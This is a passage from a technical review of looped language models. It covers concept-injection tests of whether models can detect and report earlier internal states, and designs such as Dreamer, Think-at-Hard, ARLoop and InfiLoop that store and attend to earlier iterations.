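Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran the cleanest test of access to earlier states, on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added a concept to layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers during the first turn of a conversation, kept the resulting cache, and switched the injection off before asking the model about it. The first reply was fixed in advance, so it contained no clues about the concept.

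With a plain prompt, the model's probability of answering yes was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. A test that only sampled replies would have missed this difference. The researchers then added a document that explained how the cache carries internal states forward and quoted Lindsey's abstract. The probability rose to 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

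The model could also pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Its answers carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. It did very well on "programming" and "death" but never identified "cats" or "bread". Steering had stopped by the time the model answered, and the answer was a digit, so the result can't be explained by steering making the concept's name more likely.

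Oddly, though, when the question asked only whether some concept seemed salient, the model did best after a page of meaningless filler text, with 84 percent accuracy compared with 50 percent for guessing. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. The wording of the question strongly affects whether a reply expresses whatever the model has access to.

In the Qwen model, the evidence for "yes" appeared around layer 48, approached certainty around layer 60 and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Chen and colleagues judged only finished replies, so they would have missed a signal like this in Ouro.

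Macar and colleagues traced how such a signal can arise in Gemma. Using tools that split an MLP's output into separate features, they found "gate" features in the later layers that push the reply toward "No" by default. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of other features each respond weakly to planted vectors in certain directions. Together they reduce the activity of the gate features, and the answer changes from "No" to "Yes".

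To check this, the researchers left the injection in place and set the top gates back to their activity in normal runs. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When the claim of detection was already written for the model, its success at naming the concept fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent, so naming mostly uses a different pathway. Models deny detecting an injection by default partly because they are trained to refuse. Removing the internal direction that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, but also caused false alarms in 7.3 percent of normal trials.

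If Ouro has gates of this kind, they run once in every iteration, and the last run determines the output. An injection at iteration 2 could turn the gates down in that iteration without changing the output, unless a trace of the injection, or of the gates' response, survives until iteration 4. The model would then report late injections more often even if it had a working detector, so this pattern could be explained without assuming that looping prevents the model from detecting its own states.

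### Noticing a disturbance and reading a state

Feedforward models may detect injected concepts in a much shallower way than the word "introspection" suggests. Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts and argue that models detect that something has happened, but not what. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 75 percent of the time. If the model could partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled it.

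They then stopped the injection at the end of the question instead of continuing it through the reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections from layer 50 upward, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. This suggests that the model's ability to name the concept depends largely on continued injection. By the same reasoning, they accept that the injected concept persists in the Qwen cache in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, but not that the model recognizes it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede this point.

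Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what detecting an injection shows. In Lindsey's design, something is unusual on exactly the trials where the model's states have been altered, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of the two the model detected. They therefore added a third condition, in which the prompt says that the model is obsessed with some concept but its states are left unaltered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified this as an injection, and they still failed to distinguish the two when "manipulation through the text" was offered as a separate answer. A general sensitivity to irregularity explains these results without any monitoring of internal states.

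Singh and colleagues also describe a stronger sense of introspection, which requires a model to represent something about its own representations. Accuracy can't establish this, because a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a state gets too large would also be accurate.

Such a rule would be enough for a weak yes to the narrower question of whether a looped model can read an earlier iteration. If a concept injected at iteration 2 sets off an alarm at iteration 4, the answer depends on iteration 2. This access would be limited, though, because a report that something was odd doesn't reveal that the model got 12 before adding 5.

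### What a better test would need

A test on a looped model should use the same timing as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. The researcher would alter one iteration during an earlier turn, keep that turn's text fixed, and stop the alteration before asking the model about it. Ouro keeps a separate cache for each iteration, so if iteration 2 was altered, iteration 2 of a later token could read the change directly from the cache, without relying on the state passed around the loop. To separate the two routes, the researcher can restore the state entering iteration 3 to its normal value while leaving the cache altered, then restore the cache and leave the state altered. Only an answer that depends on the change passing from iteration 2 into iteration 3 would show that the loop carried information about it.

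The injection should be tested at several layers and strengths, with the strengths scaled to the size of the states at each iteration, because a single setting can mislead. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. The base model was right 89.6 percent of the time when the disturbance was at layer 0, and 37.7 percent when it was at layer 6. A null result at 80 percent depth in Ouro may likewise hold only at that depth.

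The same trials should include a probe and a test of whether the planted content affects some other answer, because the combinations mean different things:

| Probe finds the concept in the last iteration | It changes a related answer | The model reports it | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The loop has lost it, or the probe is too weak |
| Yes | No | No | Present but unused |
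| Yes | Yes | No | Used, but not reportable with this prompt |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A report that depends on the earlier iteration, if the controls hold |

A successful probe does not by itself show that a network has learned anything. Rubin and colleagues could decode the location of a strong disturbance well above chance from untrained networks with random weights.

The controls would include random vectors, questions about another model, and Singh and colleagues' manipulation through the prompt. The test should measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as well as sampled replies, and the model should identify the concept by its position in a shuffled list. Ouro should run for at most four iterations. The test would also be useful on a model with preference training and on Huginn, where earlier states should fade much faster if convergence erases them.

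The most informative question would be which iteration the researcher altered. The model couldn't answer it just from a push toward the word "bread" or a general sense that something is unusual. With four iterations, guessing is right a quarter of the time. Ouro's block has no iteration counter, so the model would have to infer the iteration from the kind of trace a change at each iteration leaves. If an external probe on the final state can't identify the iteration either, a wrong answer from the model would be little evidence about whether it monitors itself.

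## Models that store earlier iterations and attend to them

Several developers have built looped models that pass the newest state to the next iteration and also store earlier states, or something computed from them. Later iterations select what to read from this storage. Comparisons with and without the storage suggest that the oldest states are of little use.

### Depth attention

Ordinary attention looks back over earlier tokens, while depth attention looks back over the earlier states of one token. Knupp, Metzen and colleagues (2026), in *Depth-Recurrent Attention Mixture (Dreamer)*, built it into a model whose looped block is a single layer, so every layer run is an iteration. If x(t) is a token's state at the start of iteration t, the layer begins with

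y(t) = x(t) + w(t,1)·v(1) + w(t,2)·v(2) + … + w(t,t)·v(t)

Here v(k) is a value computed from the state x(k). The weights w are a softmax over scores for how well a query computed from x(t) matches the key of each earlier state. The keys and queries also encode the iteration number, the way language models usually encode a token's position in the text. Dreamer can therefore look up iteration 3 by its number, which Huginn and Ouro can't do because their blocks receive no iteration number.

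Dreamer's states have 1,024 numbers, but each stored key and value has only 128, so later iterations read a compressed version of each earlier state. After 32 iterations, the store holds 8,192 numbers for the current token. The software overwrites them when the model moves on to the next token, so memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. In a model with 16 iterations, depth attention takes 18 MB, including its weights, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million. Ordinary attention's memory use grows from 0.28 GB to 77.5 GB over the same range.

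Depth attention also uses computing power that the model could use elsewhere, so Knupp and colleagues matched the parameters, arithmetic and memory of all versions at each depth. They did so by adjusting the experts, a pool of small networks that replaces the MLP. At 32 iterations, for example, the version with depth attention has more experts, each slightly smaller. The table gives average accuracy on four math benchmarks after training on about 100 billion tokens.

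| Layer runs | Ordinary transformer | Dreamer without depth attention | Dreamer with depth attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.8% | 34.6% | 35.6% |
| 16 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 43.4% |
| 24 | 39.9% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| 32 | 39.5% | 47.6% | 51.4% |

Averaged over the four depths, depth attention added 0.8 points of accuracy, while the rest of Dreamer's design added 9.0 points over the ordinary transformer. At 16 iterations, depth attention lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, though it improved perplexity on math text from 6.64 to 6.41. The largest gain came at 32 iterations. This fits Knupp and colleagues' argument that a state of fixed size becomes a tighter bottleneck as the loop gets longer, but the gain at 24 iterations was only 0.6 points, so the evidence for the trend comes largely from one model. Depth attention also slows text generation by about 13 percent, which the matching doesn't correct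 for.

In the 32-iteration Dreamer model, early iterations mostly attend to the first few states, later ones to states from the middle of the run, and the last ones to middle and late states. Dreamer therefore uses states from more than one step back. Knupp and colleagues treat these patterns as descriptive because they didn't block individual connections to test how much the model depends on them.

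### Duo-causal attention

Depth attention covers a token's own history but not the history of other tokens. Think-at-Hard, the looped model by Fu and colleagues, covers both. At iteration d, token i can read every pair of token j and iteration k with

j ≤ i and k ≤ d

Fu and colleagues call this duo-causal attention, because it excludes both later tokens and later iterations. A token in iteration 2 reads the entries from iterations 1 and 2 at its own position and all earlier ones. A token in iteration 1 can't read iteration 2 at any position, which keeps training parallel but leaves the weak barrier between tokens in place.

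Storing earlier iterations and attending to them solves a problem that arises when tokens stop at different iterations. In Think-at-Hard, a small trained network sends only about 7 percent of tokens through a second iteration. If attention in iteration 2 read only that iteration's cache, a token with 1,000 earlier tokens could attend to about 70 of them.

Like the earlier design that Fu and colleagues describe, Think-at-Hard feeds the next iteration mainly a probability-weighted average of word vectors. Duo-causal attention gives iteration 2 more information about iteration 1, because each layer can also read the keys and values it computed then. These entries are marked with the token's position in the text but not the iteration number, so a layer would have to infer from their content which iteration they came from.

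Think-at-Hard keeps one cache per iteration, as Ouro does, and concatenates the caches so that attention can use them all at once. This takes no more storage than the usual separate caches, but each attention step covers more entries. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and up to 8,192 tokens of output, Think-at-Hard used 4.6 GB, compared with 4.3 GB for one iteration per token and 6.8 GB for two iterations on every token. It used less than the two-iteration setup because it skips some second iterations, not because of its attention rule.

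Fu and colleagues tested other attention rules in a 0.6-billion-parameter version and measured average accuracy on three math benchmarks:

| What attention can read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All iterations up to the current one | 35.9% |
| Iteration 1 only | 30.5% |
| Current iteration only | 27.4% |

The loss in the last row may come from missing context rather than from the lack of older states, because the second iteration's cache in that version is missing most of the text. The version restricted to iteration 1 has the whole text and lacks only the newer entries, so its loss of 5.4 points measures the value of newer states. To measure what older states add, Fu and colleagues would have had to send every token through both iterations and then compare attention to the second iteration alone with attention to both.

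### Attention residuals

The residual stream adds up the updates of all layers with equal weight. In 2026, the Kimi Team, which develops the Kimi language models, proposed attention residuals for ordinary transformers. Their model stores the updates separately, and each sublayer (the attention part or the MLP of a layer) takes a weighted average of them. Yao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ARLoop*, applied the method to looped models. With h(0) for the token's vector and z(j) for the update from sublayer j, the two rules are

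Plain: h(i) = h(0) + z(1) + … + z(i)

Attention residuals: h(i) = α(i,0)·h(0) + α(i,1)·z(1) + … + α(i,i)·z(i)

The weights α come from a softmax over how well each stored update matches a learned vector q(i). Dreamer computes its query from the current state, whereas q(i) is the same for every token in every text. Each sublayer of each iteration has its own q(i), so iteration 4 can weight the stored updates differently from iteration 2, even though both run the same layers.

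Storing updates separately matters when one cancels another. Suppose sublayer 3 writes 12 into one entry of the stream and sublayer 8 writes −12. The plain sum is 0, so later layers cannot recover the 12 from it. With attention residuals, a later sublayer that puts a weight of 0.9 on the first update and 0.1 on the second gets 9.6.

Storing every update would take a lot of memory, so the Kimi Team also proposed grouping consecutive updates into blocks and storing only the sum of each block. Yao and colleagues use this version. Their 140-million-parameter model has six layers, or twelve sublayers, and stores two sums per iteration, each covering six sublayers. If the 12 and the −12 fall into the same block, they cancel permanently.

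Yao and colleagues compared three kinds of access. PreNormLoop is a looped transformer with the plain sum. The full-history version of ARLoop reads all blocks so far, and the sliding-window version reads the token's vector and the three most recent blocks. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on held-out web text.

| Parameters | Iterations | Plain sum | Full history | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
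| 140M | 2 | 17.48 | 17.27 | 17.30 |
| 140M | 3 | 16.91 | 16.46 | 16.38 |
| 140M | 4 | 16.59 | 16.07 | 16.03 |
| 370M | 2 | 12.83 | 12.68 | 12.55 |
| 370M | 3 | 12.48 | 12.27 | 12.17 |
| 370M | 4 | 12.27 | 12.01 | 11.99 |

The plain sum also contains the updates from older iterations, mixed together, so ARLoop's gain over it doesn't measure the value of access to those iterations. ARLoop adds control over the mixture, which helps a little even without a loop. With a single iteration, perplexity falls from 18.37 to 18.26 in the smaller model.

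The last two columns address the question more directly. The three-block window spans one and a half iterations, so during iteration 4 it no longer reaches iteration 1. The updates from iteration 1 also drop out of the state, since the weighted average replaces the sum, and their information survives only if later updates repeat it. Yet the window version predicts text slightly better than the full-history version. On ten other benchmarks, full history was slightly ahead at four iterations, with 44.09 against 43.73 percent in the smaller model and 50.93 against 50.76 in the larger one. Differences this small could easily reverse in a second training run.

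Attending to earlier iterations adds little memory during training, which already keeps the intermediate results to compute gradients. At 140 million parameters and four iterations, all three versions used about 33 GiB. On average, full history trained about 15 percent slower than the plain sum, and the window about 10 percent slower. During text generation, the full-history version would have to store up to nine vectors for the current token after four iterations, and more with each further iteration, while the window stays the same size.

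### Why the newest blocks suffice

The full-history model attends mostly to recent blocks. At sublayer 47 of 48, the three most recent blocks and the token's vector together received 96 percent of the attention weight. Yao and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the same layers write similar updates in every iteration and the later updates have been refined more. They found high cosine similarity between blocks from different iterations.

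If an old block b′ is nearly the same as a recent block b, then

αb + α′b′ ≈ (α + α′)b

Because the recent block contains nearly everything in the old one, the model can move the weight α′ from the old block to the recent one with almost no effect on the result. The old block then receives little weight, but its contents may still matter because the model reads them from the recent block.

An ordinary transformer lacks this redundancy because each layer has its own weights and performs a different computation. Yao and colleagues trained one with 24 layers, the same number that the small looped model runs in four iterations. Its blocks were much less similar to one another. The ordinary model's perplexity rose from 13.65 with full history to 16.78 with the sliding window, while the looped model's changed from 16.07 to 16.03.

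High similarity doesn't mean that nothing is lost. A small difference between two blocks can carry information, as Merin's hidden digit in Ouro's states showed, and cosine similarity would hardly register it. The result also depends on a separate ingredient called value residuals, which add an extra learned vector for each token to the attention values in every other layer run. Without value residuals, the small model with three iterations had these perplexities:

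| Version without value residuals | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 18.19 |
| Full history | 17.52 |
| Sliding window | 18.20 |

Here the older blocks improved perplexity by 0.68 points, and the window no longer had any advantage. Yao and colleagues suspect that in deep loops the vectors of different tokens become too similar, and that value residuals prevent this by preserving information about each token's identity. The older blocks may do the same when value residuals are missing, but this can't be the full explanation because the window always includes the token's own vector.

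A larger test used only the window. Two models, each with 600 million parameters and three iterations, were trained on the same 180 billion tokens. ARLoop solved 40.9 percent of GSM8K problems, and the plain-sum model solved 35.7 percent. Yao and colleagues also removed the contributions of single layers and measured how much the later layers changed. Layers in the second and third iterations accounted for a larger share of the total effect in ARLoop than in the plain-sum model. Later layers therefore use what recent iterations computed, which attention weights alone could not establish.

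Better access to earlier iterations did not help ARLoop improve beyond the number of iterations it was trained with. Yao and colleagues took a version trained with up to four iterations, ran it for up to eight, and trained new query vectors for the added iterations. Perplexity stopped improving after the fourth iteration.

### InfiLoop's running sum

A model that runs thousands of iterations can't store them all. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* describes InfiLoop, a puzzle solver with 7 million parameters that keeps a weighted average instead. After each run of the block, the model gives the output z(t) a positive weight e(t), which depends on how well z(t) matches a single learned vector. Each further iteration multiplies the weights of all older outputs by a factor β below 1. The model updates two running totals and divides one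 by the other:

N(t) = β·N(t−1) + e(t)·z(t)

D(t) = β·D(t−1) + e(t)

h(t) = N(t) / D(t)

The next iteration starts from h(t), which equals the average the model would get by storing every output and weighting it by score and age. The two are equal because each output is scored only once, when it appears, and all old weights shrink by the same factor. Running totals wouldn't be enough in ARLoop, because each sublayer scores the old updates again with its own query.

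InfiLoop's averages don't preserve the separate outputs. If β = 0.5 and every output has a weight of 1, outputs of 4 and then 8 give N = 0.5 × 4 + 8 = 10 and D = 1.5. Outputs of 8 and then 6 give N = 0.5 × 8 + 6 = 10 and the same D. The two runs are identical from then on, so later iterations can't recover which outputs came before. InfiLoop does pass more information from one iteration to the next, since an old output can still have an effect after a bad new one, but it can't retrieve the output of a specific iteration.

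The weight on old outputs also decays quickly. The trained value of β is about 0.44, so at equal scores an output has less than 0.03 percent of its original weight after ten more iterations. A high score delays this. The developers measured a median log-score of 7.25 for outputs that encode a fully correct sudoku and 2.75 for outputs with 20 wrong cells. The correct output therefore starts with 90 times the weight, and decay cancels that advantage after five to six iterations.

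InfiLoop has an inner and an outer loop and keeps a pair of totals for each. These totals bring its stored state for one sudoku to 582.8 KiB, three times the 194 KiB of a plain loop, and this size doesn't grow with the number of iterations. In the longest run, which has 24,960 layer applications, storing every output of the two-layer block would take about 1.2 GB.

### Latent overthinking

Fu and colleagues and InfiLoop's developers both use the term "latent overthinking" for iterations that spoil a correct result, but they measure it differently. Fu and colleagues measured it on single words. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model with Ouro's design, the second iteration corrected 8.7 percent of next-word predictions and broke 2.1 percent, raising accuracy from 73.1 to 79.7 percent. If the model had kept every prediction that was right after the first iteration, accuracy would have reached 81.8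 percent. Doing so requires knowing the right word in advance, so this figure is only an upper limit on the accuracy that a perfect memory of the first answer could give.

The InfiLoop paper compares whole solutions on Sudoku-Extreme from InfiLoop and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a looped solver of the same size that passes only the latest output to the next iteration. Both models ran for 72 outer updates of 26 layer runs each.

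| | TRM | InfiLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Cells right at update 36 that turned wrong at least once by update 72 | 20.9% | 2.4% |
| Predictions changed per puzzle, updates 36 to 72 | 77.0 | 24.0 |
| Change in wrong cells per puzzle, updates 36 to 72 | +0.21 | −1.25 |
| Solved puzzles lost within 36 further updates | 19.7% | none |
| Puzzles solved after 72 updates | 58.1% | 90.9% |

The fourth row covers only puzzles that both models had solved by update 36. After TRM solved one of them, the change in its state fell to about 3 percent per update, then rose again to 10 percent. The change in InfiLoop's state fell to 0.3 percent.

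The first row overstates how much TRM permanently forgets, because it counts every cell that was wrong at any point. The number of wrong cells per puzzle rose by only 0.21, so TRM must have repaired almost as many cells as it broke. It can do this because the block receives the puzzle again at every step and can recompute a lost digit.

The size of InfiLoop's lead is also uncertain. In a second experiment on Sudoku-Extreme, the paper groups the results after the same 1,872 layer runs by the number of empty cells. The gap between the two models is at most 23.4 points in any group, so the overall gap can't be larger than that, but the earlier scores of 90.9 and 58.1 percent differ by 32.8 points. TRM also reached 83.65 percent after 24,960 layer runs in the second experiment, which doesn't fit a steady decline with depth. The developers probably used different versions of TRM, since they mention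 retraining it for the later comparisons.

A second baseline, the fixed-point model by Movahedi and colleagues, uses damping and keeps no weighted history of its outputs. After 24,960 layer runs it solved 91.63 percent, compared with 92.74 percent for InfiLoop. A loop that converges can thus preserve its solutions almost as well as one that averages over its earlier outputs. InfiLoop reached similar accuracy in fewer layer runs, though. It solved 90.9 percent after 1,872, while the fixed-point model was at 90.1 percent after 3,744.

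### Does InfiLoop verify itself?

The update can also take a form that shows how far each new output moves the state:

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t)·(z(t) − h(t−1)), with γ(t) = e(t) / (β·D(t−1) + e(t))

The step size γ lies between 0 and 1. If all outputs had the same score, γ would settle at 1 − β, or 0.56. In the trained model, it averaged about 0.40 while the model was still searching, jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the puzzle, and returned to 0.56 within six updates. On puzzles that the model never solved, γ stayed low. InfiLoop's developers call this "self-verification" because the model gives little weight to wrong boards and a large weight to the correct one, without labels marking which is correct.

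A step of 0.91 means that the new output outweighs everything the totals have retained by about ten to one, so the signal affects what the next iteration receives. To test its effect on accuracy, the developers removed the score and left only the fixed decay. Accuracy at 1,872 layer runs fell from 90.9 to 84.8 percent when they removed it from the finished model, and to 84.1 percent when they trained a new model without it. The score therefore adds 6 to 7 percentage points, but most of InfiLoop's accuracy doesn't depend on it, because a moving average with a fixed step already does well.

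The score used for "verification" is a dot product between a normalized output and a learned vector, much like a linear probe. The mechanism doesn't separately check the board against the rules of sudoku, so the score can only reflect a sign of correctness that the block has already written into the output. That sign could be the model's confidence that the board is complete, which goes along with correctness in a trained solver. A complete board with two confidently wrong digits would help distinguish them. If the score stayed high there, it would be measuring confidence. The developers report that the median score falls as the number of wrong cells rises, but this doesn't show whether the score measures correctness or confidence, because the model is probably also less confident that a board with 20 wrong cells is complete.

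Once the puzzle is solved, the state barely changes because the block keeps producing nearly the same output, so z(t) − h(t−1) is close to zero. The connection does not lock in the solution, although the paper's introduction describes the state as frozen. At a step size of 0.56, each new output still replaces more than half of the old average. The step size would be the same if the model had settled on a wrong board with a constant score.

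Even a perfect score of this kind would only compare the newest output with the total weight of the past iterations, without measuring what any of those iterations contained.

### How much are older states worth?

InfiLoop provides another direct test. Its developers also trained versions with the decay fixed at different values and measured the share of 7,680 sudokus that each solved.

| Weight of older outputs | Solved |
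|---|---|
| Grows with age (β = 1.82) | 2.0% |
| Does not depend on age (β = 1) | 38.4% |
| Shrinks with age (β = 0.55) | 74.0% |
| Shrinks with age, β learned from 0.55 | 82.1% |
| Shrinks with age, β learned from 0.10 | 66.3% |

A version that keeps old outputs at full weight does much worse than one that reduces their weight over time. Reducing it too fast also seems to hurt, since a β near 0.10 in the last row makes the model almost a plain loop. The best setting retains information from a few iterations. ARLoop had a similar result at four iterations, where three blocks (16.03) did slightly better than two (16.17) or five (16.14). Dreamer is a partial exception, since its depth attention reaches far back and helped most in the longest loop, but Knupp and colleagues didn't compare full access with a short window.

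The gain in perplexity may be small partly because later states usually contain whatever was useful in earlier ones. In the experiments where a frontier of solved positions moves along a sequence, each iteration needs only the newest result. The benchmarks in this section also score only the next word or the finished grid, so training does not encourage the model to keep earlier information once it stops helping the answer. A model with a small gain might still use old states well if a task required them. To test this, a task could require the model to report a running total from an earlier iteration after the total has changed, with too few iterations left to recompute it from the prompt.

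### Self-report remains untested

The experiments on these four designs measure perplexity, benchmark accuracy, puzzle solutions and attention patterns. None tests whether a model can report what it computed in an earlier iteration. Stored states give a model more to report on, but it may not be able to put them into words. The designs also differ in what stored information would still be available when the model is asked.

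| Design | Stored for each token | After the token is finished | Sign of the iteration number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | A short key and value per iteration | Overwritten | Encoded in keys and queries |
| Think-at-Hard | Keys and values of every layer and iteration | Kept for later tokens | None on the entries |
| ARLoop | The token's vector and recent blocks | No longer needed | Separate query for each layer run |
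| InfiLoop | A weighted average per loop | Kept until the puzzle ends | None |

In a conversation, a question about an earlier answer comes many tokens after that answer. By then Dreamer has overwritten the depth record of the answer's tokens, and ARLoop no longer uses its blocks. Both models still have the ordinary key-value cache, so a later token can read traces of those iterations, as it could in Ouro. InfiLoop solves puzzles and cannot answer questions in words.

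Think-at-Hard is the best candidate for a test. Its developers fine-tuned it from Qwen3 on worked solutions, so it writes text, and its second iteration at a later token can attend directly to what the first iteration computed at an earlier token. A researcher could use the planted-concept test proposed for Ouro and isolate the effect of the stored entries by blocking attention from iteration 2 to those of iteration 1. Because only about 7 percent of tokens take a second iteration, the researcher would have to force one on the answer tokens.
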